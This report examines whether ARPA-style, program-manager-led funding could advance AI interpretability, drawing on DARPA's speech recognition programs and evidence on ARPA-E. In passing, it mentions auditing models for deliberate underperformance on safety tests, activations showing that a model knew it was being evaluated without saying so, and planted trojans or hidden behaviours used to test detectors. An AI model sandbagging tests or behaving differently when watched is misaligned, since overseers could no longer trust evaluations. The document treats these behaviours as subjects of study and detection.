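# Government research programs led by program managers, and whether they can advance AI interpretability

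## What interpretability research is and how a program-manager-led program works

Interpretability research explains why an AI model behaves as it does, especially from its internal workings, in a form that people can check and use. Universities, non-profit institutes and AI companies carry out most of this work. Governments pay for part of it, and some have done so through a program manager, an official with a short fixed term who defines a problem, picks research teams, sets dated targets and can stop work that falls behind. The arrangement goes back to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the US government founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Other agencies copied it, including IARPA for the intelligence services and ARPA-E for energy, and this kind of research funding is now often called the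 "ARPA model".

In 2026 the United States launched AI Forge, a program for interpretability. Whether the ARPA funding model suits this subject is an open question. The model depends on targets that outsiders can measure, but interpretability researchers have no agreed measure of success. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, lists the lack of accepted metrics among the field's main problems.

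### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The intermediate results for a particular input are called activations. Engineers design a training process that adjusts the weights over a great many examples until the outputs improve, rather than choosing the weights themselves. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that engineers almost never understand the mechanisms that result. Anyone who has the file can read every weight, but the list of numbers does not show which weights work together or what they do.

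The mechanisms can also be unlike anything a person would design. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers recognised only in retrospect. It is also unclear what the parts of a network are, because many single neurons, the obvious candidates, seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been "superposition", the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading the features over overlapping combinations of neurons.

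Cammarata now disputes that explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that he and others misread the original evidence. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the units he examined have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent remain obscure. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. The disagreement matters to a funder because a program to find the parts of a network needs some idea of what a part is.

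### Who wants explanations, and three tools for producing them

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. The goal depends on the customer. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a model wants to know why it reached that conclusion about this patient. Engineers want to locate and repair faults and predict how the model will act in situations they have not tried. An auditor needs evidence of tendencies that the model's outputs may not reveal, such as deliberate underperformance on a safety test.

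Auditing already has working examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into readable text. Anthropic used it before releasing its model Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the activations suggested the model was aware of being evaluated, although its written output did not mention this. Explanations of this kind would be of little help to the doctor, and the auditor may have no use for an explanation that reassures the doctor.

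Three older tools recur in the cases below.

- A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the model's output. Some image models have learned to identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and a good saliency map for such a model would mark the fingers.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether some piece of information is present. With activations from a few hundred film reviews, for instance, a probe might learn to separate the favourable reviews from the hostile ones.
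- A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. One feature might be active when a chatbot is refusing a harmful request and silent nearly everywhere else.

All three can produce convincing results where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of comparisons it made, showed "significant" brain activity. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. A probe on the activations from 300 film-review sentences still distinguished positive from negative sentences better than chance. Other researchers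 had already found that saliency maps can stay plausible after a model's weights are randomised, and that sparse autoencoders can extract apparently meaningful features from random networks.

### The life of a program

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) identifies four parts of the ARPA model: a flexible organisation, bottom-up program design, discretion in choosing projects, and active management of the chosen projects. All four depend on the program manager, whom ARPA-E calls a program director.

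Program managers come from universities, industry or government and stay only a few years. At DARPA they typically serve less than five years, according to its *Program Managers* page, and the agency says the limit creates urgency. DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* states that they must be US citizens and able to hold a security clearance, so the pool of candidates is narrower than the research community. Program directors at ARPA-E serve three-year terms. Designing a program there can take up to half the term, so a director typically creates only one, which might provide $30 million for ten teams.

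The idea can come from someone other than the manager. Managers visit laboratories, hold workshops and listen for themes that several groups have arrived at independently. In *ARPA*, a set of lecture slides, Fuchs quotes a DARPA manager to whom a scientist had shown a graph of how a property of silicon-germanium varied with its composition. The manager told him that the graph's two points weren't enough for a program and asked for a third, which arrived by fax the next day. He then gave the scientist a "seedling", a small exploratory grant, and gave roughly $2 million to an IBM researcher who had noticed the same effect.

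Before a program can start, the manager has to defend it. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, left a list of eight questions for this purpose, and the agency still puts them to every proposed program. In paraphrase, DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* asks:

1. What is the aim, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new about the approach, and why should it work?
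4. Who would care, and what would change if it succeeded?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will it cost?
7. How much time does it need?
8. Which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it has succeeded?

The last question is hard to answer for interpretability because an exam needs known correct answers, and nobody has these for how a large language model works.

The manager takes the answers to DARPA's leadership. *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), a manager's account for the Computing Research Association, describes a thirty-minute presentation to the agency's Tech Council, thirty minutes of questions, and a decision soon afterwards. If the program is approved, the manager writes the solicitation, which DARPA calls a Broad Agency Announcement. It describes the problem and the contributions sought from "performers", DARPA's word for the teams it pays. A former manager recalls in *The DARPA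 Model* receiving five to ten times as many proposals as the program could fund, and considers this a mixed blessing because each one takes a great deal of work to write.

The model differs most from ordinary science funding in how it selects projects. DARPA managers can choose research teams without outside peer review. ARPA-E's directors collect reviews but do not have to follow the reviewers' ranking, and the results of their choices are one of the few things about the model that researchers have measured. Azoulay and colleagues see two advantages in this freedom. Review panels tend to mark down novel proposals, and a ranked list ignores how projects fit together, whereas a manager can deliberately back two rival approaches to the same problem. Managers also assemble teams. For the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, Robert Taylor passed over the large contractor Raytheon for a group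 that included the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, which he thought was a better cultural fit.

Work then proceeds in phases. Each phase has milestones, which are results due by a set date, and continued funding may depend on meeting them. A good milestone is derived from a target for the whole program. ARPA-E's GRIDS program for electricity storage, set up in 2010, considered only proposals with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, and the battery industry later adopted that figure as a benchmark. DARPA and ARPA-E performers report every quarter. How strictly managers hold them to the plan has varied with the director. In the 1960s and 1990s, DARPA preferred to issue broad announcements and bet on the right people, while Heilmeier and, from 2001 to 2008, Tony Tether insisted on milestones and "go/no-go" reviews.

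Many programs add a safeguard beyond the four parts that Azoulay and colleagues describe. A test and evaluation team, separate from the performers, measures their results. In machine learning, the team often tests methods on sequestered data, which the performers never see, so they can't tune their methods to the answers. This gives the manager evidence other than the performers' own reports.

Managers can respond to that evidence by changing a project's budget, timetable or milestones, or by ending it. An agency can better afford to pick controversial projects if it can end them early. Some will be bad, but it loses less on each if it can stop paying after a year.

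Successful programs end too, because DARPA does not sustain the technologies it starts. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 5134.10* (2013), the directive that governs the agency, makes its director responsible for speeding the handover of successful programs to the armed services. DARPA's *Our Research*, a page archived in 2016, warns that the people who ran a finished program have typically moved on and may no longer be able to answer questions about it. Handover is harder still without a government customer. ARPA-E has a team that helps the groups it funds take their work to market, but a committee of the National Academies concluded in 2017 that this effort needed rethinking.

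Azoulay and colleagues hypothesize that these practices work only as a set, so a manager who can select risky projects but cannot stop them may do worse than an ordinary grant panel. At the time of writing, no one had tested this hypothesis on research programs.

### Grants and company laboratories

Under a conventional peer-reviewed grant, the researcher proposes the question, a panel scores the proposal, and the winner then works largely unsupervised. Azoulay and colleagues distinguish who generates the idea from who controls the work after it is funded, two choices that the ARPA model combines. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute leaves both to the scientist, and the scientists it supports publish more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose National Institutes of Health grants have pre-defined aims. This is an argument against close management. Defenders of the ARPA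 model reply that exploration still happens, but the manager does it when designing the program and choosing among approaches. The program's success then depends on the manager's talent. Azoulay and colleagues call this the dark side of discretion, and they add that a manager who leaves within three years is only loosely accountable for the outcome.

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are a third competitor in interpretability. Their research teams already have access to the weights, training data and computing power, and they can change direction quickly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year Anthropic's team has moved from a long-term attempt to understand networks fully towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without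 writing it down. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Neither team had to issue a solicitation or renegotiate a contract to make the change. However, a company chooses problems that matter to its own products, and it has no obligation to let an independent team test the results.

### Where the model fits

Azoulay and colleagues argue that this way of funding research suits mission-oriented research on "nascent S-curves" within an inefficient innovation system. Interpretability could plausibly meet or fail each of these three conditions.

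A mission, in their sense, has quantifiable goals and measures that track progress towards them. Their example of a poor fit is the National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionise the understanding of the human brain, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain. The same objection applies to understanding language models. Interpretability would meet the condition if its goals were narrower. For example, testers can plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask performers to find it, or build a network around a known program so that a correct explanation exists. Nanda likewise wants his field to work on objective proxy tasks linked to concrete safety goals. Interpretability would not meet the condition if success on such tasks revealed little about models in which nobody had planted anything.

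The S-curve plots a technology's performance against the research effort put into it. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology matures. A "nascent" technology is at the bottom of the curve, where it exists but few people have explored it and the room for improvement is large. Interpretability seems to qualify, since *Unboxing the Black Box* finds that current research is limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones. It may even be too young for an ARPA program. Azoulay and colleagues regard fundamental understanding as a possible by-product of such a program, never its purpose, and interpretability might need basic science first because researchers still disagree about what a neuron represents. The field could also move so fast that a program of three to five years would still be improving one technology after other researchers had moved to another.

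The innovation system matters because the case for public money is that private firms would not otherwise do the work, or could not bring it into use. Energy inventors face heavy capital costs and established competitors, and defence suppliers may find that secrecy rules prevent them from selling elsewhere. In pharmaceuticals, by contrast, the path to market is clear, because start-ups take a drug through early trials and larger firms buy them out. Frontier labs that hire interpretability researchers and apply the results to their own models also have a clear path to use. They have weaker reasons to pay for tools that let outsiders inspect their models, or for methods that work on a competitor's models. The condition on the innovation system is met to the extent that such gaps exist and a program can fill them. A program can hardly fill them if the researchers it funds lack access to the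 relevant models.

### Telling real progress from illusory progress

In the sections that follow, a result from any program counts as a real advance if it predicts or changes behaviour on unseen cases, beats simple baselines, still holds when the model or conditions change, and is used outside the program.

Predicting unseen cases is the first test of an interpretation, because an explanation invented after the fact can fit almost anything. Sharkey and colleagues treat every interpretation as a hypothesis and ask what it predicts about how active a component will be on new inputs, what deleting the component will do, and where the network will fail. One team that believed it understood how an image network detects curves checked its account by replacing the relevant parts with handmade ones.

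A baseline is the result that a simpler method, or no method at all, would have produced. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights and crediting the method only with the difference. For probes, this removes some findings and shrinks many others. Comparing a method with simpler ones matters as much. Nanda points to work on evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, where adding a chosen direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods. Sharkey and colleagues consider fair comparison on real tasks the field's highest standard, and found in 2025 that few researchers attempted it.

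Interpretability results also have to hold on data other than the data they came from. In one experiment, people assigned very different meanings to the same direction in BERT's activations, depending on which collection of texts supplied the examples. Each interpretation was persuasive by itself, but an engineer could not have used any of them to predict what the direction would appear to mean in another collection.

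Use outside the program is the slowest evidence to arrive and the easiest to misjudge. Azoulay and colleagues note that a good battery design may take decades to affect the market, so a lack of outside use a year after a program ends proves little. Interpretability results may be adopted faster. In late 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box* reported only limited application outside research. Within months, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool was part of a release audit, although at the company that had built it.

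Illusory progress is a rise in the measured score that fails these tests. Suppose a program's milestone is 90 per cent accuracy for probes that detect deception, and its performers raise accuracy from 70 to 92 per cent in three years. If the same probes' accuracy also rises from 68 to 90 per cent on a network with random weights, the performers have become better at exploiting the test material and have learned next to nothing about deception in the model. Sequestered data would not reveal the problem, because the same shortcut would work on the hidden examples. The program has to plan the random-network comparison when it designs its evaluation.

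## DARPA's speech recognition programs, 1971 to the 1990s: two ways of setting a target

DARPA has twice run a large program to make computers recognise speech, and it set the target differently each time. In 1971 it specified what a system should do five years later, but did not settle how to test it. One system met the target, and DARPA ended the funding anyway. From the mid-1980s DARPA gave every team the same recordings, scored the results with one formula and repeated the test each year. This second program continued well into the 1990s. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) traces the leaderboards now common in machine learning back to it.

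### A specification for 1976

Speech recognition had a poor reputation when the first program began. Existing systems could handle a few hundred words if the speaker paused after each one. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories published a letter attacking the scientists and engineers who believed a machine could recognise continuous speech, and a National Academy of Sciences committee he chaired advised against the project. Lawrence Roberts, who directed DARPA's computing office, started it anyway. According to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), he wanted a system that recognised 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including the computer scientists Allen Newell and J.C.R. Licklider, recommended 1,000 words, a limited number of speakers and a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to the program, called Speech Understanding Research,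 and intended to follow it with five more years.

The advisers' specification was unusually concrete, and they gave it only "a moderate chance of success". The table compares the specification with the 1976 results of Harpy, a Carnegie Mellon University system. The figures come from Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* and from *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues.

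| | Specification, 1971 | Harpy, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many, cooperative | Three men and two women |
| Setting | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Tuning to each speaker | Slight | 20 training sentences |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Language and task | Highly artificial syntax, highly constrained task | Fixed grammar for requests to a document database |
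| Semantic error | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | 28 million instructions |

Semantic error is the share of sentences whose meaning the system got wrong, so a word error that left the meaning intact does not count. Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon's other final system, got at least one word wrong in 19 per cent of its test sentences but got the meaning wrong in only 9 per cent.

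*Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977) lists the five main contractors and four specialist ones that DARPA paid. Carnegie Mellon's group built a series of systems that it expected to throw away, each of which neglected some parts of the problem to learn about others. Hearsay-I, from 1972, used separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning. Dragon, from 1974, put all three kinds of knowledge into one network of probabilities and searched every path through it. Dragon made mistakes in 51 per cent of sentences, compared with 69 per cent for Hearsay-I, but Dragon was five to ten times slower. Bruce Lowerre's 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes how a systematic comparison of the two led to Harpy.

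Before Harpy could recognise speech, a program combined the grammar, the pronunciations of each word and the rules for how neighbouring words run together into a single network of 15,000 nodes, which took 13 hours to compile. Every route from the start of the network to its end was a permitted sentence. When someone spoke, the software divided the sound into short segments and matched them to the network from left to right. After each segment it kept the best route so far and any others that scored within a set margin of it, and dropped the rest. This technique, called beam search, kept many routes when the sound was ambiguous and few when it was clear. Harpy was so fast because it typically had to match only about 3 per cent of the nodes.

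### What the specification left open

Reddy, whose group built Harpy, called the program one of the few cases in which a five-year prediction in AI came true on time and within budget. Others, at DARPA and in the research community, thought it had failed. The National Academies attribute the disagreement to the tests, whose details nobody had worked out at the start. The specification had no figure for how many speakers counted as "many", or for how artificial the syntax could be.

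The syntax mattered a great deal. A measure called the branching factor gives the average number of words that the grammar allows next. Harpy's grammar had a branching factor of 33, so although the system knew 1,011 words, it usually had to consider only a small fraction of them at any point. HWIM, the system from the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, answered questions about travel planning with a branching factor of 196. Over four words, a factor of 33 allows about 1.2 million sequences and a factor of 196 allows about 1.5 billion. Erman and colleagues reproduce the final results:

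| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Semantic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% |
| System Development Corporation (SDC) | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% |

Hearsay-II's error rate nearly tripled when its grammar became looser, which supports the suspicion that Harpy's target was easier than its 1,000-word vocabulary suggests. The test used so few sentences, though, that 9 per cent amounts to two mistakes. Grammar also can't explain the whole ranking, since SDC's system had a more restrictive grammar than HWIM and still did worse. Only Harpy and Hearsay-II had the same task and the same test data. Erman and colleagues write that there was no agreed way to correct the other systems' results for differences in task, speakers and recording conditions.

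The specification permitted Harpy's use of an artificial language, but it was unclear how far Harpy's success would carry over to other conditions. In a separate test on spoken digits, its word error rate was 2 per cent when it was tuned to each speaker, 7 per cent when it was not, and as much as 11 per cent over a telephone. Reddy acknowledged that the network needed a lot of memory and would not extend easily beyond 10,000 words, the vocabulary that Roberts had originally wanted.

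DARPA could have learned more by testing the final systems on a common task. Lea mentions in *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions* that his laboratory studied the feasibility of one during the program, but the final systems still ran on different tasks. In July 1977, the same laboratory, which had been one of the program's contractors, won a contract to review the program. The program had already ended, so the review could not shape the tests.

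By then DARPA had decided against the second five years. Licklider explained that the program had met its main objectives but produced no "conspicuously good demonstrable device", and that it was too early to push for a working system. The computer scientist Mark Stefik reported a different criticism, that short-term goals and milestones had come too soon for an undeveloped field. Both accounts suggest that a clear milestone does not protect a program if the people deciding on its renewal want something the milestone doesn't measure.

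The program's most lasting result came from Dragon, the slow system of 1974. James Baker had built it using hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each with its own probabilities for the sound it produces and the state that follows. Most AI researchers at Carnegie Mellon wanted instead to give machines explicit knowledge of language. Baker and his wife Janet founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and in 1997 the company released a dictation program for continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Measured by use outside the program, Speech Understanding Research made a real advance, but the advance took two decades to show, and testing systems against the 1976 target did not identify it.

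### The same test for everyone

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984. Charles Wayne, the program manager whom Church and Hestness credit with the revival, centred the program on evaluation. In their view, no other kind of program could have won US funding at the time, because the AI boom of the 1970s had ended in disappointment. This time, DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the methods and criteria of evaluation in advance.

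The design combined shared data, a fixed metric and independent scoring. Doddington recalls in *CSR Corpus Development* that shared collections of recordings were a priority from the beginning. DARPA used one collection, Resource Management, for five years, then replaced it with a harder one meant for unlimited vocabulary, natural grammar and spontaneous speech. The National Bureau of Standards, later renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the yearly tests and scored the results.

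The metric was word error rate. A scorer lines up the system's output with a reference transcript, counts the differences and divides by the length of the reference:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose the speaker says "move the two ships to port" and the system outputs "move two chips to the port". The system has deleted the first "the", substituted "chips" for "ships" and inserted a "the" before "port". It has made three errors against six reference words, an error rate of 50 per cent. The metric is crude. It counts the misplaced "the" as two errors but "chips" for "ships", which changes the meaning more, as only one, and a system that inserts enough words can score above 100 per cent. Aligning the output with the reference also takes care. Fisher and Fiscus, in *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, describe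 NIST's work on pairing words by how similar they sound. But the same rule applied to every team, and a team could not improve its score by choosing an easier subject.

A word error rate is meaningful only for a particular task. Harpy got 3 per cent of words wrong on its document-retrieval task in 1976. Two decades later, the best systems did worse on Broadcast News, a test using radio and television recordings, because the speech was far less restricted. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues report in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (1998) that the lowest error rate on this test fell from 16.2 per cent to 13.5 per cent in a year. Systems that had to finish within ten times the length of the recording got error rates as low as 16.1 per cent, about the same as the previous year's overall best.

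Progress continued on other tasks, and in 2016 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.8 per cent on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, and claimed to have matched human transcribers. The same work had an error rate of 11 per cent on CallHome, another set of telephone calls, according to the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The Switchboard result was therefore a poor guide to the error rate on a similar benchmark.

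### Why the common test worked, and what it cost

The linguist Mark Liberman, who took part in these programs, explained their success in the abstract of a 2011 talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). He wrote that the evaluations began as an attempt to guard against fraud. Pierce had accused the field of untrustworthiness in 1969, and the arguments over Harpy had shown how hard it was to judge a team's result on its own task. With new recordings and an outside scorer, the next test would expose an inflated claim.

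Liberman considered communication the larger benefit. Because every team had worked on the same problem, each could see which of the others' ideas had lowered the error rate and try them on its own system. The National Academies likewise found that all the participants quickly adopted the most successful techniques, which soon reached commercial products. Groups without DARPA contracts also took part, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. DARPA therefore benefited from research it had not paid for, and a newcomer with a good method could show that it worked without first building a reputation.

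It is uncertain how much the tests contributed to the fall in error rates, because computers also became faster and collections of recordings larger over the same years. The central statistical method was also older than the tests. Baker had used it by 1974, and IBM kept developing statistical speech recognition after DARPA stopped funding the field. The evaluations are therefore better evidence that a common test can spread and refine a method than that it can produce a new one.

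Critics objected that yearly scoring encouraged small improvements to the methods that already scored best. The National Academies accept that it may have narrowed the range of approaches, and report that some saw it as a sign of DARPA's retreat from basic research. As Dragon illustrates, an unfamiliar method may need several years to beat a well-tuned rival, and a team that comes last each year may not be given that long.

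Defenders can answer that small gains compound. Errors on Broadcast News fell by about one sixth between the two tests. If the tests were equally hard, ten years of gains at that rate would remove more than four fifths of the errors. Scoring also helps outsiders whose methods are unfashionable but perform well. These are good arguments for using the design in speech recognition in the 1980s, when researchers already had a promising statistical approach to improve. They are weaker for a field that is still looking for a promising approach, as interpretability may be. A manager in such a field could use the common test to check claims while protecting some teams from its rankings for a few years.

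### The transcript as the right answer

All of this depended on the transcript. A person who knows the language can listen to a recording and write down the words, and another person can check them. The transcript does not depend on how the machine works or on any theory of speech. It could serve as the reference only because DARPA had changed what it measured. The first program tried to measure understanding, which each team tied to its own task and database, while the second mostly measured transcription, a narrower problem that was still useful to solve.

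An interpretability program would need a similar substitute for "understanding the model". One option is to plant something for teams to find, as IARPA later did when it hid trojans in models and scored detectors on models the teams had not seen. Another is to grade predictions. If a team claimed that a particular feature makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, it could predict which of a thousand new requests the chatbot would still refuse with that feature switched off. Testers would then run the requests and score the predictions against the results, much as NIST scored words against a transcript.

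The parallel is incomplete, because a second model trained to imitate the chatbot might predict its refusals very well without explaining them, and two contradictory explanations might earn the same score. Speech researchers did not have this problem, because an accurate transcript was what the user wanted.

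## ARPA-E: what has been measured about program directors' choices

Two speech programs are too few to show whether program managers generally choose and run projects well. Most of the statistical evidence on that question comes from ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency first funded in 2009. ARPA-E is easier to study than DARPA because researchers can compare its program directors' choices with outside reviewers' scores, which the directors can disregard. It has also given researchers access to its internal records, whereas in 2018 Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers who had ever had access to DARPA's.

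Congress ordered a review of ARPA-E after six years of operation, and the National Academies published it as *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). The committee's consultants, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, compiled data at the agency's offices and removed identifying details before taking the data away. They later published their own papers using ARPA-E's records. Most of the findings below therefore cover one agency's early years and come from an overlapping group of researchers, so they do not independently confirm one another. Kearney discloses that he is an investor with a firm that backs some ARPA-E-funded companies.

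### Choosing against the reviewers' scores

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined 1,216 full proposals submitted by the end of 2015. On average, three reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on its potential impact, technical merit, team and management plan. The directors selected 31 per cent. To estimate what ordinary peer review would have funded, Goldstein and Kearney ranked the proposals in each program by average score and selected as many from the top as the director had funded. For a director who had funded nine projects, the peer-review portfolio was the nine highest-scoring proposals. They called a project "promoted" if the director had funded it from outside that portfolio.

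The directors evidently gave the scores some weight, but not much. Promoted projects made up 55 per cent of the 165 that had finished by the end of 2015. If the directors had ignored the scores, the share would have been closer to 69 per cent, the proportion of proposals they turned down. An extra point of average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking.

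Program directors also favoured proposals that divided the reviewers. Suppose one proposal scores 3, 3.5 and 4, and another scores 2, 3.5 and 5. Both average 3.5, but the standard deviation of the second proposal's scores is one point higher. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that the second proposal is about 14 percentage points more likely to win funding. The directors seem to have been looking for strong support from at least one reviewer more than for disagreement itself. A high top score helped a proposal, and a low bottom score did not hurt it. When Goldstein and Kearney excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews, the effect of disagreement was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of a high top score grew.

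Several directors said in interviews that they ignored reviewers' scores and read the comments. Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words from those comments and found that only "creative" predicted selection after accounting for the average score. This result could be due to chance, because they tested so many words and "creative" appeared in just 2 per cent of reviews. The interviews also indicate that directors wanted a mixture of approaches. For example, BEEST, ARPA-E's program for electric-car batteries, funded new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs that did not use lithium.

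Goldstein and Kearney found no consistent difference between promoted projects and other funded projects in how often they led to a paper, a patent application or a sign of commercial interest such as private investment. This is limited support for directors' discretion. Promoted projects were an estimated 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a paper, with a standard error of 7.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point disadvantage to a 9-point advantage. When Goldstein and Kearney ranked proposals by their lowest score instead of their average, promoted projects were 14 points less likely to produce a patent application. The comparison also omits the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected to make room for their own choices, and it is unknown what those teams would have achieved with the money.

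Research on other organisations gives reasons both for and against overruling reviewers. The National Academies cite a randomised experiment in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, a bias that a director could correct. They also cite a study of National Institutes of Health grants in which a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer follow-on patents, so a director who ignores such scores loses useful information. In a study of hiring, people whom managers hired despite low test scores left their jobs sooner.

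ARPA-E's directors also differed in the share of projects they selected against the ranking, from about 30 per cent in one program to 91 per cent in another. An agency average is therefore a poor guide to what a new director will do.

### Revising and ending projects

After selection, the director and the team negotiate a budget, a timetable and a set of milestones. They meet at least once a quarter. If the team has missed a milestone, the director tries to find out why, and may then lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone altogether. If the team has met it easily, the director may make later ones harder. Each quarter the director also rates the project green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (has missed major milestones and may not recover). Over the projects' lifetimes, 55 per cent of the quarterly ratings were green, 38 per cent yellow and 7 per cent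 red. The National Academies calculated how often a rating changed from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red ratings improved by the next quarter, which is an argument against ending projects automatically after one bad review. But the director who gives the rating also helps set the milestones, so a project can turn from red to green because the team solved its problem or because the director made the target easier. The table does not show which happened, and the consultants could not determine this either because ARPA-E's database did not systematically record why milestones changed.

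At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17 per cent had such changes in a quarter or more of their reporting periods. The true figures are probably higher, because staff sometimes edited a target without creating a new entry. On average, directors added $0.2 million to a project's budget and half a year to its schedule.

Directors ended few projects early. The National Academies count 25 terminations, but their assessment gives the number of completed projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another, so the rate could be either 6 or 11 per cent. Nearly all the terminated projects had a red rating in their last quarter. In SWITCHES, a program for power transistors, ARPA-E cancelled two of the 14 projects within two years.

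Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, treat these powers as options to abandon, shrink or expand a project. They found that staff changed timelines especially often, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or money was cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management limits the risk of a portfolio of uncertain projects. That is plausible, since staff seem to have cut weaker projects, but a cut can also disrupt good work. To separate the two effects, an agency would have to leave some struggling projects alone and track their results.

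Projects often last nearly as long as a director's term, so 70 per cent of them changed director at least once. The National Academies found no link in the records between a change of director and early termination or a poor final rating. But they also reported in their case studies that a new director may lose interest in an inherited project, and that frequent meetings burden research teams.

### Papers, patents and start-ups

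Comparisons within ARPA-E cannot show whether the agency does better than a conventional funder. Goldstein therefore compared its awards with those of two other parts of the Energy Department, the Office of Science, which funds basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), which funds applied work. She left out projects led by national laboratories. The National Academies report these results:

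| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one paper | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Funding per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

After Goldstein controlled for the size and length of the awards, ARPA-E no longer led the Office of Science in papers, but it still led EERE in papers and both offices in patents. Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti published a similar comparison in 2018. According to the think tank ITIF (2018), their main result was that an ARPA-E project was five times more likely than other Energy Department research projects to produce both a patent and a paper.

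The offices have different jobs, which weakens this comparison. Basic scientists have little reason to patent, and engineers improving an established product have little reason to publish. A measure that requires both a patent and a publication will therefore favour an agency working between basic and applied research, however well its directors choose. The result is still evidence against the view that an agency must give up scientific output to get inventions.

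In a 2020 study in *Nature Energy*, Goldstein and three colleagues also compared ARPA-E-funded start-ups with other clean-technology start-ups. The ARPA-E companies patented at twice the rate of the others, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*. The commercial results were less encouraging, as not all the funded companies survived and the researchers warned that an investment gap might remain. Goldstein told Federal News Network that her team used patents as a proxy because cheaper or new products take longer to appear.

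An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study left out start-ups that grew out of university research the agency sponsored. The omission could matter because all 20 companies that the National Academies identified as forming after an ARPA-E award came from universities. These are also the companies most likely to owe their existence to the agency.

### What the comparisons leave open

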